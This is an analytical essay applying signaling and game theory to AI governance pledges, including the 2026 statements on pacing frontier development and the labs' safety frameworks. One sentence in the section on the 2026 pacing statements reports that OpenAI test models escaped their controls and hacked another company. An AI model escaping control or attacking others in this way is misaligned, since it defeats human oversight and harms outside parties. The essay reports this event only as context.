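# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in AI Governance Commitments

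## How a commitment can tell us about future behavior

An AI governance commitment is a public promise by a government or company about how it will build, test, sell or regulate artificial intelligence. Governments and AI developers have made many since 2023, including summit declarations, lists of voluntary pledges, and safety frameworks in which companies set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Few have the force of law, and most carry no penalty for a signatory that ignores them. Signaling theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how observers learn about hidden intentions from words and acts, can help outsiders judge how much weight to give these commitments. It distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk takes nothing to make, can't be checked and brings no penalty if false. A costly signal imposes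 a loss on the sender, either at once or if the sender goes back on its word.

### The observer's problem

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model knows better than outsiders how much revenue it is willing to give up to keep that promise. Signaling theorists call such a hidden characteristic the actor's type. Regulators, customers and rivals care about it because it affects whether the company will keep its promise once doing so becomes expensive.

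Asking a company whether it will be cautious does not help much, because cautious and reckless developers both gain from a reputation for caution. Both would like lighter regulation, easier recruitment and calmer customers. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes the same problem between states, where a state cannot credibly convey private information if others know it has an incentive to bluff. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to AI and national power. Suppose that the United States expected to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and that its rivals were considering a preventive attack. The United States would want to reassure its rivals if it meant to leave them alone, but also if it meant to dominate them, at least until it had the advantage.

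A signal is any statement or act from which observers may infer an actor's type or future conduct. Whether the inference is sound depends on who else would have sent the same signal. If every type sends it, which is called pooling, observers learn nothing about type from it. Observers can tell types apart when each sends a different signal, which is called separation. Most real cases fall between the two.

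A signal can also move from separation toward pooling, as happened on online labor platforms that let freelancers state, for free, how many hours a week they had for new work. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring*, the indicator worked early on, and workers who showed high availability received more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Researchers later found that 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and that these workers accepted invitations at barely higher rates than the rest. Because the indicator was useful, free and unchecked, nearly every worker had a reason to claim high availability. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses this weakness in AI companies' signals, using "fakeability" to mean how hard it is to send a signal successfully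 without performing the action it should accompany.

### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, works out when separation can last. In its example, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount *y* of education, which has no effect on productivity. Its cost, counting time and effort as well as fees, is *y* for the less productive applicants and *y*/2 for the more productive ones.

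Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least some threshold of education, *y\**, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Applicants then have no reason to acquire any amount other than zero or exactly *y\**. A less productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so goes without if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so acquires it if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, a less productive worker would net only 0.5 with the education and so takes the wage of 1, while a more productive worker nets 1.25 with it. Each round of hiring then confirms the employer's belief.

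Separation fails if the threshold is too low or too high. At 0.8, both groups gain from acquiring the education, so everyone has the credential and the employer soon discovers that it no longer predicts anything. At 2.5, neither group acquires it. Both outcomes are pooling, because the two groups send the same signal in the first case and no signal in the second.

Spence's result depends on what he calls his critical assumption, that signaling costs less for more capable workers. Without it, everyone facing the same wages would make the same choice. An expensive signal therefore proves little by itself. It has to be less worthwhile for the type of sender that the observer is worried about. A pledge to delay any model that fails a safety test may meet this condition, because it costs a company less if it would have delayed the model anyway.

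Separation also leaves honest senders worse off in this model. They net 1.25, whereas an employer able to see their productivity would have paid them 2. The model also depends on repetition, since the employer's beliefs settle through repeated hiring and seeing the results. People who watch AI companies have had far fewer rounds to learn from, but they have one advantage. Spence chose job applicants because they enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signaling, so the cost of the signal has to take the place of reputation. Governments and large companies make promises repeatedly and can lose a good reputation.

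### How far a signal should move belief

Between perfect pooling and perfect separation, an observer needs a measure of degree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies one. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reliable actor is one that will keep its word when doing so hurts it. The prior odds are the observer's odds, before seeing the signal, that the actor is reliable. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a reliable actor would send the signal divided by the probability that an unreliable one would. The posterior odds are the odds the observer should give that the actor is reliable after seeing the signal.

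Suppose 95% of reliable actors and 90% of unreliable ones would sign a pledge, and an observer starts with 1 to 1 odds that a given actor is reliable. If the actor signs, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, so the odds rise to about 1.06 to 1, a probability of about 51%. Equivalently, out of 100 reliable actors and 100 unreliable ones, 185 would sign, and 95 of those would be reliable. The observer learns almost nothing from the signature, even if the pledge is solemnly worded or has many signatories.

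If only 10% of unreliable actors would sign, the ratio rises to 9.5 and the probability to about 90%. The probability also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who at first thought only one actor in ten was reliable would again end up at about 51% after seeing this much more selective pledge.

Observers can't look up these percentages for an actual AI pledge, so they have to estimate them from the costs and benefits of signing for each type of company or government. This is why so much of signaling theory is about costs.

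### Revealing intentions and changing incentives

The signals discussed so far are evidence of something already true about the sender. A commitment can also help us predict what the sender will do by changing the sender's incentives. Suppose a company has privately decided to have outside experts test its next model, and then announces the tests. The announcement may reveal the plan without making the tests any more likely. Suppose instead that an undecided company signs a contract under which it forfeits a large sum if it skips the tests. An observer can then expect the tests to happen without knowing whether anyone at the company cares about safety.

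Patell and Guest work through the difference in a set of small games. A state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It sends a signal, and a rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. If there is no war, the state gains its AI advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V* to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

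Suppose *c* is 10 and *V* is 30. If the signal is a one-time, nonrefundable payment, a restrained state will pay up to 10 to escape the war. An aggressive state will pay up to 40, because it escapes the war and then collects the 30. The aggressive state would pay any price the restrained one would, so the payment does not distinguish them. This reverses Spence's condition, because the aggressive state has the stronger motive to send the signal. The payment also does not affect later behavior, since the money is gone whether or not the state exploits its advantage.

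The signal can instead be a penalty that a state incurs only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 30, even an aggressive state does better to hold back, so both types send the signal and keep to it. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, but it can still safely refrain from war. A pledge that everyone signs (pooling) therefore doesn't reveal a signatory's type, but it may still be worth having if the penalty for breaking it is large enough.

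These games describe an extreme case, a state on the verge of overwhelming power, so their conclusion about money paid in advance may not apply to a company deciding whether to delay a product. The two routes to prediction are also hard to separate in practice. Patell and Guest point out that a signal that informs others often also changes the sender's incentives, because it puts the sender's reputation at risk.

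### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists long worked with two ways of making a signal costly, which James Fearon set out in 1997 as sinking costs and tying hands. Quek noticed that the two differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. These distinctions allow four combinations, and the literature had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs.

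Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the scheme to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table gives one of the brief's examples for each kind.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
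| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment | Later, once or in a stream | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. Read strictly, this definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

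Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. A government laboratory for testing AI models would likewise combine a sunk cost, the building, with an installment cost, the annual budget. The sender may stop paying installments. Quek observes that such a signal may therefore need the support of a tied-hands promise, for example a public pledge that makes cutting the budget embarrassing.

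Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. A state that builds bomb shelters during a crisis pays for them immediately but recovers part of the cost, in lives saved and damage avoided, only if it goes to war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. CSET's example of interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, works in a similar way if inspecting them saves the developer money by catching faults early. The developer then has an incentive to do what it promised.

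Quek also tested whether people respond to these differences. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about a single kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiment measured what participants believed, not whether anyone keeps such commitments. Participants also knew the exact size and kind of the cost, whereas someone reading a company's safety policy has to work out both.

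### The main commitments, by date

- July 2023: leading AI companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House.
- November 2023: governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024: AI companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- February 2025: a summit in Paris ends with a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign.
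- February 2026: a summit in New Delhi produces a further round of voluntary undertakings.
- September 2026: President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on controls and outside auditors.

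## When a costless declaration still carries information

Most of the commitments in that list cost nothing to sign, but some may still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) think it is a mistake to dismiss all such statements, or to believe that talking generally leads to a good outcome. Cheap talk doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, but listeners may act on it. If speaker and listener want similar things, a misinformed listener will do something that hurts the speaker too, so the speaker has a reason to tell the truth even though lying carries no direct penalty.

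In their simplest example, an applicant named Sally faces an employer with two jobs to fill, one that demands high ability and one that suits someone of low ability. Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability were high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it were low. She will then tell the employer her true ability, and the employer can believe her without an expensive credential of the kind in Spence's model. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

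Free signals also work in some real markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Any seller can list at a round number, but only a seller in a hurry wants to accept a lower price for a better chance of selling. On the freelance platforms, by contrast, nearly everyone gained from claiming to be available, so the claim stopped being informative.

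### How closely interests must align

Speakers and listeners usually share some interests and not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a free message can convey in that case. In their model a sender privately observes some quantity and sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval the true value lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

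Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants its safety rules to be as strict as the danger warrants. The developer also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, since an accident would hurt it too, but it always wants them *b* points less strict than the regulator does. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the strictness it wants and the strictness the regulator sets. A regulator that is unsure of the danger therefore does best to set the strictness at the average of the values it thinks possible.

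Let *b* be 10. The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed the reported figures, a developer whose model was at 60 would report 50. If the regulator learned to add 10 to each report, the same developer would report 40, and so on.

A coarser report can work. Suppose the developer says "low" for anything below 70 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator answers "low" with 35, the middle of that range, and "high" with 85. A developer at 80 would like rules of 70. Telling the truth gets it 85, which is 15 points too strict, while lying gets it 35, which is 35 points too lax, so it tells the truth. A developer at exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either answer, so the boundary falls there.

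The boundary in this example is at 50 + 2*b*. As interests diverge it moves up the scale, and "high" covers less and less. When *b* reaches 25 the boundary hits 100, so every developer says "low" and the regulator is left with its initial guess of 50. Closer interests allow finer reports. The developer can credibly use *N* grades only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100, which gives these limits:

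| Gap between the two sides (*b*) | Most grades the developer can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so the message conveys nothing |

These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the listener ignores the message and the speaker has no reason to make it informative. Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible among people who share a language. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. For an AI company's declaration, the answer depends on *b*, which nobody outside the company can observe. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same declaration because one thinks the company's interests are close to the public's and the other does not.

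### Two tests for a promise

Most AI declarations are about what the speaker will do, which the speaker can still change. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to do what it said. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the statement is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

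Consider two AI developers, A and B, who must each decide whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, counting both profit and safety. The numbers are invented. In the coordination table, each developer likes a joint slowdown best:

| Coordination table | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 9, 9 | 1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1 | 5, 5 |

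If developer B slows, developer A gets 9 by slowing and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 5 by racing. Each does best to match the other, so they may both race even though each would do better if both slowed. Declaring "we will slow down" is self-committing here, because a developer that expects its rival to believe the declaration and slow would rather slow too.

If *p* is the probability that B slows, slowing is worth 1 + 8*p* to A and racing is worth 5 + 2*p*, so A should slow when *p* is above two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. If A starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, B's statement needs a likelihood ratio above 2 to persuade A to slow.

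The statement is not self-signaling, however. If B secretly intended to race, it would still want A to slow, because it would then get 7 instead of 5. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection about a similar game between two hunters and concluded that talk would not help them. Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal. If B is confident that A believes it, it does better to keep its word, so it has a reason to lie only if it doubts it will be believed.

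The difficulty would disappear if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 7, perhaps because regulators and customers would turn against the only company that refused to slow. A developer that meant to race would then prefer its rival to race as well, so it would have no reason to falsely promise to slow down.

The racing table swaps the 9s and the 7s of the coordination table:

| Racing table | B slows | B races |
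|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

Now A gains 2 by racing instead of slowing if B slows, and 4 if B races. B's promise to slow fails both tests, because B would break it even if A believed it, and B wants A to believe it whatever B intends. A has no reason to slow even if it trusts B completely, so it should ignore the promise. Both developers would still prefer a joint slowdown, at 7 each, to a joint race, at 5 each, so their executives can sincerely regret the race while continuing it.

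A promise that would mean nothing in a single round can be credible when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two rival firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each restricts output until the other cheats, and neither discounts the future too heavily, both may do best to keep to the bargain. Antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices this way, which would make little sense if such talk never worked. A similar arrangement between AI developers would require each company to notice when the other had stopped slowing down.

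Companies that all want to slow down may also disagree about the terms, such as when to start and who should be ahead when they do. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analyzed firms deciding which of them should enter a market with room for only one. Costless talk helped them coordinate partially, but not completely if there was even a small conflict of interest.

### What laboratory experiments add

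Experiments suggest that people often don't follow the incentives in the racing table. According to Farrell and Rabin, people playing such games for moderate stakes behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does, and not otherwise. With the numbers above, a player who would feel more than 2 points' worth of guilt at racing past a partner who had slowed is in effect playing the coordination table, so a promise to that partner can carry information.

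Some people also seem to tell the truth when lying would benefit them. Farrell and Rabin describe a bargaining experiment in which participants had private information and could talk freely. The participants captured more of the potential gains from trade than purely self-interested bargainers could in theory.

Talk is less useful for coordination when both sides send messages. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1989 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, in which players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. They coordinated much better when only one player could send a message than when both could. Many players also announced plans they would have had no incentive to carry out, apparently hoping the other player would go along with them.

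These results carry over poorly to firms. A person who breaks a promise to a laboratory partner feels any guilt directly, but a company's decision to train a model passes through managers, boards and investors, most of whom promised nothing. The stakes in an AI race are also many times larger than anything a researcher can pay participants, and they may outweigh a good deal of guilt. Laboratory players usually know the payoffs, while the main difficulty with AI companies is finding out which payoff table applies to them.

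### The statements on pacing in 2026

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that test models had escaped its controls and hacked another company, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It noted that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It is useful in the coordination table because a developer that privately wants to slow will still race if it does not know that its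 rival wants to slow too.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to hosting the evaluators.

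Rivals replied to Amodei's essay within days, and the Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected several of the responses. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to host evaluators as well. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, wrote, "Dario is right." Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that details remained to be worked out. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk had not outlined any policy.

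These endorsements are weak evidence of which table applies, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the coordination table, a chief executive who wanted a joint slowdown would welcome the essay. In the racing table he would welcome it too, because he gains if his rivals slow and loses nothing by agreeing. The endorsements could still matter if the coordination table already holds, since each company now has some public reason to think that the others would follow if it slowed.

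Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that in Amodei's plan any real slowing depends on other parties. This is accurate but weak evidence of insincerity. Slowing alone is worth 1 in the coordination table, so even a sincere developer would make its slowdown conditional. But an insincere developer would choose the same condition, because it may never be met.

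Critics have also given reasons why Amodei might call for pacing whether or not he intends to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Both arguments make it more likely that an executive with no intention of slowing would have written something similar, so the essay is weaker evidence of his intentions, though neither argument shows that he was insincere.

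One of Altman's posts was a little more informative than the general agreement around it. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate lawfully. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a waiver or legislation before starting to provide confidence in its safety. An executive who wanted an excuse to do nothing would have had some reason to insist on waiting. But Altman was discussing safety standards, which a company can adopt without slowing down.

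### Which table describes the industry

Insiders describe the companies' incentives differently. Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, wrote that by default it is in each company's interest to accelerate as hard as possible, even if this is bad for humanity. His comment, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, describes the racing table. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reported. This would be true in either table, since slowing alone is the worst outcome in both.

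Both kinds of company should also want binding rules, because a rule that forces everyone to slow raises both developers' payoffs from 5 to 9 in the coordination table and from 5 to 7 in the racing table. Support for such rules therefore doesn't show which kind a company is. But a company that praised pacing while lobbying against an enforceable limit on all its competitors would reveal that it preferred a race it expected to win.

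The most telling evidence would be what a developer does once it is confident that a rival has slowed. It would slow too if the coordination table applies, and press its advantage if the racing table does. Anthropic has since postponed its next large training run, which gives its rivals a chance to show which they prefer. But they would first have to believe the delay is real, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date.

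Observers can also ask what determines the payoffs. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its two-player race depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. When both sides prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, the model resembles the coordination table. A larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would want. Internal forecasts and board papers would therefore be useful evidence of whether executives expect the winner to take nearly everything or expect an accident to ruin the leader too.

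In the model, a leader can also pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The two tables above omit this case because they give both developers the same payoffs. The New Indian Express reads Amodei as assuming such a race with China in his essay, since he asks for controls on chip exports as well as a slower pace.

The number of developers matters too. Suppose a company benefits from slowing only if all five of its rivals slow too, and each is independently 90% likely to do so. The chance that all five slow is about 59%, below the two-thirds required in the coordination table. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about an Anthropic pledge from June that applied only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept."

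### Vague wording

Crawford and Sobel's result implies that some vagueness is unavoidable, because a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can be believed only about broad categories. Drafters often make statements vaguer than this to attract more signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the July statement for doing this skillfully. It asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible without asking for a slowdown, used "pace" where earlier campaigns had said "pause," and avoided spelling out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore all sign.

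Supporting "pacing" reveals less about how cautious a signer is than promising no large training run before a stated date, because a reckless company would hesitate to make that promise but can support pacing almost as readily as a cautious one. The long list of names is still informative, and Mowshowitz took it as strong evidence that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are frightened by the prospect.

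Vague wording also makes a statement less useful for coordination, since a rival can't match a slowdown without knowing its size. In his September essay, Amodei specified that pacing means companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe, not that they halt training or technical progress. A company could decide that its current schedule was adequate, change nothing, and honestly say that it was pacing.

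Amodei's second essay, of November 30, was more specific. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he called for a law that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. He also said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. A rival can copy a 14-day wait, and a journalist can ask whether the company followed it. But the wait exempts research on safety and security, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research that is.

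## Promises that are costly to break

If Anthropic skipped the 14-day wait that Amodei announced, it would owe nobody any money. But some employees might notice and tell journalists, and the company would then look worse than if it had promised nothing. The announcement therefore gives Anthropic a small extra reason to wait. Political scientists call this kind of signal "tying hands", which Fearon (1997) distinguishes from "sinking costs" in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*.

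Fearon was writing about threats of war. A leader who publicly threatens to fight and then backs down may lose the support of voters, a loss known as an audience cost. A leader who expects heavy audience costs has a strong reason to carry out the threat, so a foreign government that understands this has reason to believe it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by creating audience costs and then backing down when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. A leader whose threat succeeds loses nothing, whereas money spent on mobilizing troops is gone whether or not the threat works. The drawback is a higher risk of war, because a leader whose threat fails finds it hard to back down.

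AI developers mostly promise restraint, but the same logic applies. The developer arranges to suffer a loss if it does what it promised not to do.

### How large the penalty must be

The penalty game from Patell and Guest also fits a developer and a regulator, with strict licensing in place of preventive war. The developer, which may be careful or reckless, can promise not to release a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, and it loses an amount *m* if it breaks the promise. The regulator then decides whether to impose licensing, which lowers each side's payoff by 10. Breaking the promise is worth 30 to a reckless developer and nothing to a careful one, and the regulator loses 50 because of the harm to the public.

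It is easiest to begin with the last decision, the reckless developer's choice once it has the model:

| Penalty (*m*) | Payoff from breaking the promise | Payoff from keeping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | Breaks it |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | Breaks it |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 40 | −10 | 0 | Keeps it |

Patell and Guest assume that an indifferent actor keeps its word, so the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Like the two kinds of state, both kinds of developer then promise and comply, because the regulator would license any that refused.

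Changing the size of the penalty would not make the promise reveal whether a developer is careful or reckless. If only careful developers promised, the regulator would trust every developer that did. A reckless developer would then promise too, because it would escape licensing and end up with at least 0 instead of −10. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signaling before Fearon separated them. In this game the promise works entirely as a commitment, by changing what the developer will do.

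If the penalty is only 20, both kinds still promise, but the reckless one breaks its word. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the promise and should act on its initial estimate, as it would have without the promise. It should impose licensing if it thinks the chance of recklessness is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

Patell and Guest find one case in which a promise distinguishes careful developers from reckless ones. Suppose that restraint itself also hurts a reckless developer, perhaps because a rival might overtake it, so that keeping its word gives it −15. With a penalty of 45, breaking its word also gives it 30 − 45 = −15. It does better to refuse and accept licensing at −10, so only careful developers promise. But if refusing gave it −20 instead of −10, the reckless developer would promise too. Heavy pressure on companies to sign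 a pledge can therefore make their signatures less informative.

Observers rarely know the gain from breaking a promise. Suppose the gain could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A penalty of 30 would then deter a breach 30% of the time, and a penalty of 80 would deter one 80% of the time. The chance of getting caught also matters. If outsiders detected only half of all breaches, a penalty of 60 would deter no better than a penalty of 30 that was certain to be imposed.

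The gain from breaking a promise can also grow after the promise is made, even if the developer's intentions stay the same. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that powerful AI has made much richer.

### Reputation as the penalty

For most AI promises, *m* consists mainly of lost reputation. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used experiments within opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that people punish leaders for going back on their word. Some participants read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then did not. The United States stayed out in both stories, so the difference in approval measured how much approval the president lost by making an empty threat. This loss appeared in a wide range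 of conditions and grew with the level of escalation.

It is harder to say whether the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough to make someone keep it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the cost of going to war, though a leader who has made a rash threat has to choose between the two. They therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The equivalent for an AI company would be to compare the customers it would lose by breaking a safety promise with those it would lose by releasing its model six months late.

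People may also punish broken promises for reasons unrelated to reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a test in which some Americans read about their own president backing down and others read about a foreign leader doing so. If they cared only about their own country's reputation, the foreign leader's retreat should not have bothered them. The researchers concluded that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general. This is mildly encouraging for AI promises because it suggests that people with no stake in a company may still object when it breaks its word. But people who express disapproval in a survey may not accept the expense or trouble of switching to another AI provider.

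*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) tested promises of restraint, which resemble AI safety pledges more closely than threats do. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. The buildup was the same either way, so the difference in ratings measured the effect of the broken promise alone.

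| Country breaking its commitment | Change on the four-point scale | Change in the share likely to believe future commitments |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.40 | −18 percentage points |
| Japan | −0.16 | −5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Americans penalized a rival more heavily than an ally. Takei relates this to evidence that people blame outsiders' bad behavior on character and their own side's bad behavior on circumstances. The same bias could protect AI companies, since customers, investors and employees have the most power to punish them and tend to be on their side. The companies' harshest critics already distrust them and have little business to withdraw.

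Takei's other results were weaker. Eight other ratings covered support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the country's government and citizens, and breaking the commitment significantly lowered only three of them. Earlier studies, including one by Quek, found that Americans punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In 2023, Takei and a colleague repeated one of the studies other than Quek's and could not reproduce the effect.

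A penalty can reassure people only if they know about it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) makes this point about threats. If people in the target country do not realize that a leader would suffer for backing down, the cost does not work as a signal. Some evidence suggests that decision makers do pay attention to such costs. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both affected their judgments of a leader's resolve.

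Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would restrain a state with an overwhelming AI advantage. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish promise-breakers in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. An AI company is more constrained because it still needs customers, staff and permission to operate, but its shareholders may be as forgiving as those voters if a broken promise makes them money.

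### Why leaders avoid clear promises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders avoid threats that would trap them. They usually warn of grave consequences without specifying what they will do, when, or in response to what. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

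Vague threats leave room for excuses. A leader can argue that the threat did not cover the opponent's action, that a minor measure fulfilled the threat, or that the response is still being prepared. An AI developer can similarly argue that a model falls just below the danger threshold in its policy, that partial safeguards satisfy the policy, or that better safeguards will come later. Unlike a leader in a crisis, the developer can also publish a new policy.

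The penalty that matters is therefore the smallest one a developer could face for getting out of its promise. Suppose a developer would gain 30 by releasing a model. It would lose 50 by openly breaking its promise, but only 10 by rewriting the promise beforehand. The developer will rewrite it and release the model, even though the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain from release.

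Snyder and Borghard also found that voters care more about whether they like a policy than whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed war punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Customers who want a more capable AI model may likewise not mind if its release breaks a promise.

Audience costs are hard to observe partly because they may work by preventing empty threats. Leaders who expect heavy penalties for bluffing will not bluff, so historians will rarely see those penalties imposed. Snyder and Borghard tried to get around this by examining how leaders made decisions in crises such as Suez and the Cuban missile crisis. The same difficulty applies to AI pledges. If companies seldom break them openly, the penalties may be deterring them, or the pledges may require little.

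### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made a clearer commitment than most. The company said it would pause training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It could loosen this rule in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. An October 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

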